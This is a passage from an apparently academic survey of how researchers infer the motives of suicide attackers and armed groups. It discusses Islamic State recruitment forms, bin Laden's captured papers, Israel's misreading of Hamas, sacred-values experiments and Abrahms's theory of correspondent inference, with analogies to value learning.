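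Later evidence is more favorable to Lankford. His list of cases had no comparison group, but Varaine (2023), in *Dying to die*, compared suicide attackers with other terrorists in the United States between 1948 and 2017. The suicide attackers were more likely to have suffered abuse as children, grown up without one or both parents, or had trouble in their relationships, all of which are known risk factors for suicide.

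Risk factors can make people more likely to carry out a suicide attack even if they have no wish to die. People with few close ties give up less by dying, and they may be more eager to please a group that takes them in. Organisations also choose among the volunteers. The organisers Merari studied preferred unmarried men, and they refused only sons, partly because they wanted to look decent. Biographers may also search harder for childhood misery in a suicide attacker's life than in the life of someone who planted a bomb and left.

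One commentator on Lankford's book proposed a thought experiment that would settle whether suicidal feelings cause people to become suicide attackers. If a drug could prevent such feelings, and half the communities in a region were randomly chosen to receive it, Lankford's theory predicts that fewer attackers would come from the treated communities. The proposal requires giving the drug in secret, which would be unethical. Introducing ordinary treatment for depression in some districts before others would be a weaker test.

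### Roles that recruits chose on a form

When foreigners arrived in Islamic State territory in 2013 and 2014, officials asked them about their education, work and religious knowledge, and whether they wanted to be ordinary fighters or take a suicide role. The officials recorded the answers on a form for each recruit, and in 2016 a defector passed thousands of these forms to journalists. Researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, studied more than 4,600 of them and found that about 12 per cent of the recruits had chosen a suicide role.

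These recruitment forms have two advantages over interviews with prisoners. They record a choice made before anyone had succeeded or failed, and they include people in the same organisation who could have volunteered to die and did not. Andrew Morris's *Who Wants to Be a Suicide Bomber?* (2020) compares the two groups. A World Bank analysis of the forms found that better-educated recruits were more likely to choose a suicide role. This is evidence against the idea that volunteers for death mainly have nothing to lose, at least if education improved their prospects at home. It is little evidence about despair, because the form had no question about how recruits felt.

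A recruit gave his answer to an official of the organisation he hoped to join, so he may have wanted to seem brave. But boasting was risky, because the organisation could hold him to his word. His answer is therefore more credible than a slogan shouted at a rally but less credible than the act itself, and Rafik's case shows how much can change between the answer and the act.

Recruits' choices also depended on the roles the organisation offered. Al-Qaida in Iraq kept similar records of foreign recruits, which American forces captured near Sinjar in 2007. More than half of the recruits whose role it recorded were to be suicide bombers. This does not show that they were four or five times as eager to die as the Islamic State's recruits, because Al-Qaida in Iraq was fighting underground and had little other use for foreigners who did not know the country, while the Islamic State held cities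 and needed soldiers and officials.

Merari and colleagues cite an analysis of the Sinjar records by Joseph Felter and Brian Fishman, who compared recruits by how they had been recruited. Only 18 per cent of those recruited by a family member volunteered for a suicide mission. Among those recruited through an acquaintance, a neighbour, an activist or the internet, the share ranged from 58 to 100 per cent. Relatives may have steered recruits away from suicide missions, or people who wanted to die may have avoided telling their families. The Palestinian organisers' accounts make both explanations plausible, since eight of the ten who discussed the matter said an operation must be cancelled if the family found out.

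### Al-Qaida's public aims and bin Laden's papers

Leaders leave behind more writings and statements than their recruits do. In *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, Gregory Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt (2010) inferred al-Qaida's objectives from those of its leaders. Their method comes from decision analysis, where an analyst normally asks a client why each aim matters until the client names the aims they value for their own sake. The result is a hierarchy in which killing Americans, for example, might be a means of driving Western powers out of the Middle East, which might in turn be a means of establishing Islamic rule there.

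Such a hierarchy improves on a bare list of demands because it separates ends from means. An analyst who mistakes a means for an end will expect the group to keep killing Americans even after this no longer serves any purpose. But Weiss and Weiss point out that using such archives to explain bombers assumes that leaders and bombers value the same things. The Palestinian organisers who preferred to stay alive are a clear counterexample to that assumption. The objection matters less if the aim is to predict which targets the leaders will choose.

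The sources are a more serious limitation. Pape and Abrahms had to decide how far to trust announced aims before they could count successes, and anyone who builds a hierarchy from speeches must make the same decision. Such a hierarchy also leaves out the leaders' beliefs. Two organisations with identical hierarchies will behave differently if the leaders of one expect a massacre to make the United States withdraw and the leaders of the other expect it to bring an invasion.

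Bin Laden's private papers record both his aims and his beliefs. American forces took them from his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in 2011. For *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022), Nelly Lahoud studied nearly 6,000 pages of al-Qaida's internal communications from that collection. In private, bin Laden had much the same aims as in public. He wanted the United States to leave Muslim countries and the governments it supported to fall.

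In Lahoud's reading, bin Laden misjudged how Americans would respond to the attacks of September 2001. He thought they would take to the streets, as they had during the Vietnam War, and press their government to withdraw from Muslim countries. He did not expect the United States to go to war in Afghanistan. The invasion shattered his organisation, and he lost contact with his associates for about three years.

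This is the best evidence so far for one of the three explanations of a failed campaign. If Lahoud is right, al-Qaida had the political goal it announced but a false belief about how to reach it. The captured papers are consistent with the complaint about American troop numbers that Abrahms and Lula found. They also undermine Kydd and Walter's suggestion that al-Qaida meant to provoke an invasion. Bin Laden's boast in 2004 that the Bush administration was easy to provoke looks like an attempt to present a disaster as something he had planned. Someone who inferred a hierarchy of his goals from his public statements could not detect this.

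The papers also bear on Abrahms's objection that a group with a false belief should eventually notice its failures. Bin Laden did notice some of them, and by 2010 he was planning attacks on oil tankers, hoping that economic damage would turn Americans against their government's policies. He had changed his method but still believed that enough pain would make the American public demand a withdrawal. We would expect someone who sees that an attack has failed, but cannot tell why, to learn in roughly this way.

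Most of the letters date from years after the attacks, so hindsight may have coloured what they say about bin Laden's earlier expectations. Many gave orders or encouragement to subordinates, and he may have tailored them to those readers. American officials also chose what to make public. They released only 17 documents in 2012, and when the Central Intelligence Agency published most of the collection in 2017, it withheld some files for national security reasons. The collection also comes from a single house, so it shows what bin Laden thought but not whether the men who planned and carried out the attacks shared his expectations.

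### What Israel believed about Hamas before October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Many of the attackers must have expected to die, though most of the killings were not suicide attacks in Pape's narrow sense. Israel had drawn the wrong conclusions about Hamas's goals from years of close observation.

The Israeli army published the main conclusions of its own inquiry in February 2025. The inquiry found that the army had failed to protect civilians, misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its abilities. The prevailing view had been that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel, did not want a full-scale war, and would respond to economic incentives such as permits to work in Israel.

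Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad in August 2022 and again in May 2023, which fitted this view. An organisation that wanted to govern in peace would have stayed out, but so would one that was saving its strength for a larger attack and wanted Israel to relax. If both would have held back, the restraint was no evidence for one goal over the other, however often it was repeated. In value-learning terms, which the inquiry does not use, Israel had a good record of Hamas's policy in ordinary circumstances but used the wrong reward function to predict what Hamas would do in others.

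More than a year before the October 7 attack, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for an assault that closely resembled it, *The New York Times* reported in November 2023. Officers considered the plan an aspiration beyond Hamas's reach. They interpreted it according to what they already believed, so the document did not correct their mistake. An observer who can see inside Alice's decision process in the poker game faces a similar problem, because they still have to decide what its variables mean.

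Israel might have learned more from public statements. In December 2022 Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, told a rally that his fighters would come to Israel in a flood. Israeli analysts had reason to discount such speeches, because leaders of armed groups often make them whether or not they are planning anything. Bin Laden's boast about provoking a war was misleading but Sinwar's threat was accurate, so always trusting leaders' public statements or always ignoring them would have been a mistake in one of the two cases.

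Israeli soldiers later captured in Gaza the minutes of ten secret meetings at which Hamas leaders planned the attack. *The New York Times* reported on the minutes, which cover January 2022 to August 2023, in October 2024. According to the minutes, the leaders first intended to attack in the autumn of 2022 but delayed while they tried to persuade Iran and Hezbollah to take part. They discussed how to keep Israel convinced that Hamas wanted calm. Their reasons for attacking included a wish to disrupt talks on normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and anger at Israeli actions at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem.

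If the minutes are genuine, Hamas's restraint was deliberate deception, and its leaders planned carefully to achieve political aims. They may have misjudged their allies. Hezbollah began firing across the border the next day but did not invade, and Iran did not join the war at the start. As with al-Qaida, the evidence suggests a familiar goal combined with too much optimism about how others would react. The minutes do not show that the leaders expected the attack to destroy Israel, the aim Abrahms recorded for Hamas in 2006.

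The newspaper said that it had checked the minutes with people familiar with Hamas, and that the Israeli military had judged them authentic in an internal report. But the minutes reached the public through one side in a war. The Israeli army chooses which captured papers to release, and papers that show cunning or Iranian involvement are more useful to it than ones that show confusion. The army was also investigating its own failure, and its inquiry did not cover the decisions of Israel's political leaders, who had approved the policy of buying calm.

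A captured document can also mislead when it is attributed to the wrong person. In September 2024 the German newspaper *Bild* published an account of a Hamas paper on the hostage negotiations and linked it to Sinwar, Hamas's leader. The Israeli army replied that the paper was old and that mid-level officials had written it as a recommendation. Israeli investigators later arrested a spokesman who worked with the prime minister's office on suspicion of leaking it to influence public opinion about the negotiations. The paper was real, but a reader who accepted *Bild*'s account would have mistaken the officials' advice for Sinwar's and drawn the wrong conclusion about what he wanted.

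Testimony may be better once a conflict is over. In the special issue that Forest edited, Jacob Shapiro notes that leaders of the African National Congress, Fatah and the Provisional IRA explained to journalists and scholars how they had decided to give up terrorism. Shapiro suggests interviewing surviving members of groups that fought successfully against colonial rule, because they no longer risk prosecution. They would have less reason to lie about what they did, but veterans of a victorious movement still have a strong motive to remember their violence as a well-judged means to independence.

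## Experiments on sacred values and willingness to die

Attackers and leaders can shape what they say about their motives. Researchers can rely less on these statements if they vary what they offer people and record how the responses change.

Suppose an armed group has refused every peace deal it was offered. An observer cannot tell whether the deals offered too little or whether no offer would have been enough, because nobody made better ones. An experimenter can make them, at least hypothetically. If the experimenter assigns the offers at random, the people who hear each one are alike on average, so a consistent difference in their responses must come from the offers. These responses are still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. But they reveal parts of the policy that the historical record doesn't cover, and so they can rule out explanations that fit that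 record.

### Three versions of a peace deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Many of the settlers would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state, and half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

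All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, but some rejected it no matter how much their people would gain. Ginges and colleagues called this group "moral absolutists" and took the issue to be a sacred value for its members. Absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than four fifths of the refugees.

Each participant heard one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. The researchers ran two such experiments with each group, and the table shows one from each group.

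| Group | Basic deal | Added material incentive | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
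| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees may settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate, but only symbolically |

Among settlers and students who were not absolutists, the material incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition, as one would expect. Among absolutists in all three groups, it increased both.

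Among absolutist students, the symbolic concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. For example, if 20 per cent would have reacted that way to the basic deal, about 11 per cent would have with the concession. The concession also cut the odds that absolutist refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters.

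The concessions were meant to have no practical effect. The settlers' deal, for example, already kept the refugees out of Israel. Ginges and colleagues also found that the concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work, as they might have if participants thought an enemy who made such a gesture was more likely to keep the peace.

The results are less direct evidence about violence than they may appear. For the symbolic concessions, Ginges and colleagues measured settlers' and refugees' support for violence by asking how much violent opposition they expected from their own people, and among the students the researchers reported a fall in anger but not in support for violence. Each participant heard only one version of the deal, so nobody turned down the richer deal after comparing it with the poorer one.

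### Strict priority and its limits

*Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* defines a sacred value as "an infinite value that cannot be traded off" against others. One way to formalize this is *strict priority*, where a person compares options by the sacred good and uses money only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

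Imagine a settler who ranks deals first by the share of the land that Israel keeps, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and then by money. No utility function that gives each deal a single real number can represent this ranking. To see why, consider only deals that come with no money (0) or with a billion dollars (1). If *x* is a smaller share of the land than *y*, the utilities must satisfy

u(*x*, 0) < u(*x*, 1) < u(*y*, 0) < u(*y*, 1).

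Each share of the land therefore has its own gap between its utility without the money and its utility with it, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap, however narrow, contains a fraction such as 3/7, so we could give each share a different fraction by picking one from its gap. But there are more shares than fractions, because a single endless list can hold all the fractions but not all the shares, which can be any number between 0 and 1. So the utility function cannot exist. This is still true if the money also varies continuously, since that only adds more deals to rank.

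Giving each deal two numbers, one for land and one for money, would solve the problem. A single number is also enough if the sacred good is all or nothing. Let *s* be 1 if a deal keeps Jerusalem and 0 if it does not, and let *m* be the payment in billions of dollars. The formula *s* + *m*/(1 + *m*) ranks any deal that keeps Jerusalem above any deal that does not, because the money always adds less than 1. But someone who maximised the average value of this formula would accept a 40 per cent risk of losing Jerusalem in return for a guaranteed billion dollars, since 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1. A single number also cannot represent the preferences of someone who refuses even the smallest risk of that kind.

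The reward functions used in value learning assign a single number to each outcome, so they cannot fully express a strict priority over something that varies continuously. But no finite set of answers could distinguish a strict priority from a very high value. A settler who rejects every offer up to $100 billion may put the land above any amount of money or may value it at $101 billion.

Strict priority also fails to explain why the incentives backfired. An absolutist gives up the same land in the basic deal and the deal with added money, so one who uses money to break ties should prefer the deal with money. If the land is infinitely valuable, a billion dollars adds nothing, and the absolutist should be indifferent between the deals. The money shouldn't make anyone angrier in either case, so people must be reacting to something about the offer itself.

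Strict priority helps explain one of Abrahms's puzzles, Hamas's refusal to accept part of the land in exchange for peace. Someone who puts land first should accept. But such a deal usually requires Palestinians to recognise Israel or renounce a claim, and someone whose first priority is to refuse those concessions on principle may reject the deal while sincerely wanting the land.

Some choices seem inconsistent even with strict priority. Philosophy Talk's *A Puzzle About Sacred Values Part II* (2019) discusses Atran's research among Indonesian militants, who generally preferred an ordinary bombing over a suicide bombing and a pilgrimage to Mecca over an ordinary bombing, but preferred a suicide bombing over the pilgrimage. Afriat's test detects this kind of cycle. Atran thinks sacred preferences may simply be circular. Philosophy Talk suggests instead that the militants thought of the suicide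 bombing as the loss of a soldier when they compared it with an ordinary bombing, and as martyrdom when they compared it with a pilgrimage.

There may be a more mundane explanation, because a majority's preferences can be cyclic even if no individual's are. Suppose a third of the militants rank the options as ordinary bombing, suicide bombing, pilgrimage. Another third rank them as suicide bombing, pilgrimage, ordinary bombing, and the rest as pilgrimage, ordinary bombing, suicide bombing. Each of the three choices that Atran reported then has a two-thirds majority, although every militant is consistent.

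### Why a better offer might cause more anger

At least four explanations fit the finding that material incentives backfired. For each, the last column of the table gives a test that Ginges and colleagues did not run.

| Explanation | Why the incentive increases opposition | What a further experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Anger stops people from weighing the benefit | The incentive works once people have calmed down |
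| Taboo on trade | The incentive makes the deal look more like a forbidden exchange | The same benefit does no harm if it does not depend on the deal |
| Bargaining stance | People hope that a fierce refusal will bring a better offer | The effect disappears if the offer is clearly final |
| A reward that includes the insult | Being treated as someone with a price is itself a loss | The effect shrinks if the other side first shows respect |

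The experiments make a general error unlikely, because people who were not absolutists heard the same offers and reacted as expected. They do not rule out an error that only absolutists make, in which anger overrides a judgement they would accept on reflection. Brain scans may not rule it out either. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025), an essay on the programme's findings, describes studies of Moroccan immigrants in Spain who supported armed jihad and of supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. When participants considered sacred values, brain areas associated with weighing costs and benefits were less active.

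Anger may have shut down the participants' deliberation, or they may have had a firm rule that left them nothing to deliberate about. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, propose that sacred values can make decisions easier for this second reason. As with Alice's poker program, we need a theory of what the internal activity means before we can use it to distinguish a goal from an error. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* adds that the researchers chose participants for their extreme views, which limits how far the results apply to other people.

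Bargaining is a poor explanation of survey answers, because no participant could expect a larger payment for sounding angry. It is still possible, since people may hope that politicians will hear about the results, and Atran's team did brief officials around the world. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) consider the objection that people who refuse money are holding out for something they value more, such as glory. They reply that any refusal can be explained this way afterwards, and that the explanation predicts nothing.

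However, the bargaining explanation does predict that people will stand on principle only when they risk little by doing so. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* with 212 business students, who negotiated in pairs. One student represented a logging company that wanted to harvest four groves of trees, and the other represented a tribe that held the land sacred. Before negotiating, some pairs wrote passionately about their principles and others wrote only about their approach. If they reached no agreement, the dispute would go to court, and the researchers told both students in a pair that they had either a 25 or a 75 per cent chance of losing the case.

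When the students expected to win, 21 per cent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent of the others. When they expected to lose, the figures were 0 and 8 per cent, not a significant difference. Tenbrunsel and colleagues concluded that some supposedly sacred issues are only "pseudo-sacred".

The percentages for students who expected to win correspond to about five pairs out of 24 and one out of 28. If the six failures were distributed randomly among those pairs, at least five would be in the first group about 7 per cent of the time. The students were also playing roles, and the land meant nothing to them outside the exercise.

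Even a real tribe that cared only about the trees would behave this way. With a 25 per cent chance of losing all four groves in court, it would lose one grove on average, so it should reject a deal that gives up two. With a 75 per cent chance, it would lose three on average, so the same deal would save one. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognise that a negotiator may see going without a deal as a greater threat to the sacred value than making a concession. The result therefore does not show that anyone would trade the sacred thing for money.

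A fully rational person might still reject money because the offer is insulting. Suppose a student values giving up Jerusalem at −50, the payment at 5, and being treated as someone who would sell the city at −20. The basic deal is worth −50 and the deal with the payment is worth −65, so the student can rationally dislike the second more. Atran and Axelrod found something similar when they asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers what compensation society should give a bomber's family. Respondents considered 100,000 dinars much less acceptable than 10,000, and a million less acceptable still. In follow-up interviews, people explained that a large sum would make it look as if the bomber had acted for money.

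Money became more acceptable when it came with an acknowledgement or apology. In 1951 Israel was desperately short of funds but refused to consider any payment from West Germany until its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had publicly acknowledged the suffering of the Jews. Atran reports that Hamas leaders likewise treated financial compensation for refugees as possible if it came with an apology. Both cases suggest people object more to what a payment means than to the payment itself. The insult explanation fits both cases well, but so does a taboo on trade, since people may no longer see money as a price when it comes with an apology.

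In two of the six experiments, the added incentive was a life of peace. The insult explanation is less natural there, because a life of peace is hard to see as a bribe, though an absolutist might still resent the suggestion that comfort could outweigh a sacred duty.

The 2007 experiments exclude the view that a material benefit makes any deal more attractive, and they also exclude strict priority as a complete account. They count against bargaining and general confusion as explanations. They do not show whether absolutists were responding to a taboo, reacting to an insult, or making an error peculiar to them. In value-learning terms, which none of these researchers use, a taboo could belong to either the planner or the reward function, the reaction to an insult belongs to the reward function, and an error belongs to the planner. Someone who wanted to serve the absolutists' interests would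 have to know which explanation was right, because helping them correct an error may mean accepting the deal, while respecting their goal means refusing it.

### Prayer and attendance at worship

In *Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks*, Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan (2009) compared two explanations of how religion might increase support for suicide attacks. One is that religious belief makes people willing to support them, in which case the most devout might support them most. The other is that worshipping together strengthens people's commitment to their group. They measured devotion by how often people prayed and commitment by how often they attended services.

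In two surveys, Palestinians who attended services more often were more likely to support suicide attacks, but how often they prayed made no difference. The same contrast appeared in an experiment with Israeli settlers that used *priming*, which means bringing something to people's minds before questioning them. In a further survey of six religions in six countries, regular attendance, but not regular prayer, predicted a combination of willingness to die for one's faith and hostility to outsiders.

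The experiment matters most here because people choose how often to attend services, and those who already support attacks may prefer a mosque or synagogue where others agree with them. A survey alone cannot rule this out. The results fit Abrahms's emphasis on comradeship better than the idea that private devotion leads to violence.

In *Understanding suicide terrorism*, Liddle, Machluf and Shackelford accept that the studies support the commitment hypothesis but consider the test of religious belief conceptually flawed. There is good reason to doubt that prayer is an adequate measure, since two people may pray equally often although only one thinks God rewards suicide attackers. That belief may also come from sermons heard at services. To test it, researchers would have to ask about it directly.

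### Fighters who chose a cause over their families

Atran's devoted-actor account predicts that people will make the greatest sacrifices when they have both sacred values and *identity fusion*, the feeling of being inseparable from a group. Sheikh, Gómez and Atran tested this in *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* (2016) on 260 people from two Moroccan neighbourhoods with links to militants. According to Atran, only those who both held Islamic law sacred and were fused with a close group of comrades were more willing than unwilling to make costly sacrifices for that law.

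In *The devoted actor's will to fight*, Gómez and Atran (2017) studied people who had already risked their lives. In early 2016 their team interviewed 56 people who had fought the Islamic State at Kudilah in northern Iraq. Nineteen belonged to the Peshmerga, the forces of Iraq's Kurdish region, 17 were Kurds in the Iraqi army, and 20 were Sunni Arab militiamen. None had carried out a suicide attack, but more than a dozen of their opponents in that battle had.

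The fighters said which of five things they would do for a sacred value: die, let their families suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. The number they accepted was their score for "costly sacrifices". They also moved a small circle representing themselves towards either a sacred value or a group. Fifty-nine per cent chose at least one value over their families, and these fighters had higher scores. In a similar study in Spain, more than three quarters of participants who had to choose between a value and their family chose their family.

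Three of the five acts harm strangers, so a high score may reflect cruelty as well as self-sacrifice. Every fighter in the sample had both sacred values and fusion, so the sample cannot show whether devoted actors fight harder than others.

To check what the fighters said, Gómez and Atran compared it with whether they had been wounded. The 29 who had been wounded were willing to make more sacrifices than the rest. This is better evidence than words alone, but a wound may be bad luck, and it may itself make a fighter more committed. The Peshmerga also had the most wounded and the highest scores, so part of the link may reflect differences between the three forces.

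The fighters then rated their own side and the Islamic State on physical strength and on "spiritual" strength, meaning conviction and courage. Those who saw a larger spiritual advantage for their own side were willing to sacrifice more, while differences in physical strength did not reliably predict willingness to sacrifice. *Spiritual over physical formidability* (Tossell, 2022) found a similar link between people's own spiritual strength and their willingness to sacrifice across 11 studies in six countries.

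Gómez and Atran present these findings as a check on claims that costs and benefits drive fighters' choices. The findings count against the idea that fighters care only about material things, but someone who values a homeland above everything else can still calculate how best to win it. Participants in one of the Spanish studies rated conviction as more important for victory than physical strength, and fighters who believe this have a strategic reason to pay attention to conviction. The evidence is therefore about what fighters value, and we can infer little from it about how well they plan.

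### How common devoted actors are

The newest surveys suggest that many people qualify as devoted actors. Atran reports that about a third of the Moroccan sample qualified, as did a fifth of Gazans in early 2025, after 15 months of war. In a 2025 survey of 613 people in Taiwan who would probably have to respond to an invasion, such as reservists and emergency workers, 49 per cent qualified. Among Spaniards, 12 per cent did, and only after being reminded of terrorist threats.

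If half of Taiwan's reservists and emergency workers are devoted actors, sacred values and fusion together cannot by themselves explain why a few people carry out suicide attacks. Belief in paradise has the same weakness as an explanation. Most of the people in this research have expressed attitudes but never attacked anyone. The measures can also be very broad. *When group grievances become personal*, a brain study that used an adapted version of the sacrifice scale, counted participants as willing to make sacrifices if they chose at least one item from a list that ranged from losing a job to dying.

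Atran acknowledges that the account does not directly model leaders' strategic decisions, although leaders can be devoted actors too. When Atran and Axelrod offered Hamas's deputy chairman, Musa Abu Marzouk, a deal without a right of return, he refused, and refused more emphatically when they added American aid, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He called an Israeli apology important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. He was speaking for an organisation that might one day have to negotiate, so a bargaining stance is a much more plausible explanation of his answer than of an anonymous student's answer to a survey.

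## Experiments on how observers assign motives to attackers

An Israeli who heard Abu Marzouk's refusal might conclude that Hamas would never make peace, while a Palestinian might think he was defending his people's dignity. His words fit both interpretations, so each listener has to rely on assumptions about what such a man wants and how he makes decisions. Experiments on observers can show which assumptions people make, but not what attackers want.

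### Treating the effect as the aim

In 1965 the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed a theory of how people infer intentions from actions. Abrahms, who applied it to terrorism in the 2006 study, repeats Jones's example of a mother who shuts a door. The room becomes quieter, and her son concludes that she wanted quiet. He has made a *correspondent inference*, a conclusion about someone's aim based on the effects of their action. Observers have less reason to make this inference if they think the act was accidental or forced by circumstances.

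The boy may be wrong, because his mother may have wanted to keep out a draught. In value-learning terms, which Jones and Davis did not use, he assumes that her planner predicts the effects of her actions and selects actions to produce those effects. He also has to decide which of several effects she wanted, and he picks the one he noticed.

In the full theory, observers also compare an action with its alternatives. If the mother could have stopped the draught just as easily by drawing a curtain, the quiet is a better clue to her aim, because the curtain would not have produced it. The comparison can still leave more than one explanation. If a group could have attacked a barracks but bombed a block of flats, it may have wanted to kill civilians, or it may have chosen the flats because they were easier to reach.

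Abrahms argues that people draw this inference especially readily after terrorist attacks. An attack kills civilians, spreads fear, hurts the economy and often leads the government to restrict civil liberties. The public concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, whatever they actually demand. Since no concession would satisfy such an enemy, the government refuses to make any. In Abrahms's view, this is why groups that mainly attack civilians so rarely get what they ask for.

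### The Russian, American and Israeli cases

Abrahms illustrates the theory with three cases.

| Case | What the other side demanded | What people thought it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia after the apartment bombings of 1999 | Independence for Chechnya | 15% of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence |
| United States after 11 September 2001 | American troops out of the Persian Gulf, among other things | 15% of Americans thought that US foreign policy was partly the reason for the attacks |
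| Israel during the first Palestinian uprising, 1987–91 | An end to the occupation of the West Bank and Gaza | 66% of Israelis thought the uprising was directed against Israel's existence |

During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, about 70 per cent of Russians opposed the fighting, and the government agreed to a settlement that nearly granted Chechnya independence. In September 1999, bombs in three Russian cities killed 229 people in their homes. The government blamed Chechens, though nobody has definitively established who was responsible. Six months later, 73 per cent of Russians wanted federal troops to advance into Chechnya and 19 per cent wanted negotiations.

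In August 1999 fighters from Chechnya had also invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan, which gave Russians a reason besides the bombings to doubt that independence would satisfy the Chechens. Some of the polls also came much later. In one from November 2002, a month after Chechen fighters seized a Moscow theatre, 71 per cent of Russians liked the idea of trading land for peace but did not trust the Chechens to keep a bargain. That poll suggests that people may refuse a deal because they distrust the other side, even if they think its demand is reasonable.

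The American case fits the theory most closely. President George W. Bush said the enemy hated "not our policies, but our existence". When Americans became afraid to fly, he said the terrorists wanted them to stop flying, and when the economy shrank, he said the terrorists wanted the economy to stop. Al-Qaida had hardly mentioned these supposed goals. Bush even attributed the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 to the same wish to disrupt the American way of life, though he admitted he had no direct evidence linking them to the September attacks. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory.

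The polls are less clear evidence than Bush's speeches. In one, only one in five Americans agreed that the United States had been unfair to other countries in any way that might have motivated the attacks. Someone who thought American policy had provoked bin Laden but was fair would have had to disagree. Abrahms also accepts that the United States would never have met all of al-Qaida's demands, even if Americans had understood them.

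For Israel, Abrahms relies on a study by Edy Kaufman. Only 15 per cent of Palestinian demonstrations were violent, and the uprising killed 20 Israeli civilians, but 80 per cent of Israelis thought the Palestinians' methods were mainly violent. Those who thought so were more likely to believe the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel, whatever their political affiliation. This is better evidence than a change in opinion over time, since it compares people who lived through the same events. But the belief may instead cause the perception, because people who already believe the Palestinians want to destroy Israel may see a demonstration as more violent than it is. Israel also agreed to the Oslo accords in 1993, which Abrahms attributes to American pressure and concern about the growing Palestinian population.

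The three cases cannot test the theory, because Abrahms chose only cases in which the public focused on the effects of the attacks, inferred extreme aims from them and became less willing to compromise. Like Pape, he sampled on the dependent variable. Other cases fit the theory less well. In 1995, Chechen fighters took more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk, and over a hundred people died, but the government agreed to a ceasefire and talks. Spain also withdrew from Iraq after the Madrid bombings. Abrahms calls the evidence preliminary and suggests that the inference may weaken with time, since Russians later became more open to reducing their country's involvement in Chechnya, and Americans to reducing theirs in the Muslim world.

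Scholars, like the public, can infer attackers' motives from the consequences of their attacks. In *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?*, a 2010 essay in Cato Unbound, Abrahms complains that many observers concluded that bin Laden wanted a long Western occupation of the Gulf simply because the attacks led to one, even though he had demanded the opposite. Kydd and Walter's suggestion that al-Qaida meant to provoke an invasion is open to this criticism. Abrahms's own 2008 argument is also open to it, because it treats the comradeship that terrorists gain as their main reason for joining.

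### The same demand with and without killings

Abrahms (2013), in *The Credibility Paradox*, tested the theory with an experiment on a national sample of adults. *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*, by the political scientist Joseph Young, describes the design. Participants read about a group that had captured some Americans. The group demanded the release of its jailed associates and promised to lay down its weapons in return. Abrahms randomly assigned participants to read either that the group left the hostages unharmed or that it killed them.

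People who read that the hostages had died were 20 per cent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale. They were also 23 per cent more likely to think that the group would keep fighting after its associates were free. The "paradox" is that a government has no reason to give in unless it believes both the group's threats and its promises, but killing makes the threats more believable and the promises less so.

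The random assignment shows that reading about the killings changed people's answers, which the case studies could not establish, but it does not show how. Participants knew very little about the group, so those who read about the killings may have pictured al-Qaida, while the others pictured some less notorious rebels. If so, they were drawing on what they knew about real groups, not just inferring the group's aim from the effects of its actions.

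People can also doubt a group's promises without thinking the group extreme. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that anyone facing a demand should ask whether giving in will only bring another. A stronger opponent can more easily make further demands, so its strength makes its threats more credible but its promises less credible.

In 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan controls. They varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed for more. Participants found China's promises less credible when it was stronger and more credible when it had kept the bargain. China's demand was the same in every version, and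 its promises lost credibility without any killing of civilians. Some of the distrust in Abrahms's experiment may therefore be ordinary caution.

Young objects that Abrahms's experiment used only Americans, whose ideas about terrorism may have been shaped by the attacks of 2001. A commenter on Young's article adds that a government may understand a group's aims and still refuse to make concessions, because doing so would encourage other groups to attack. The experiment is evidence about what people believe about a group, but those beliefs only partly determine how a government responds.

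### Love on one side and hatred on the other

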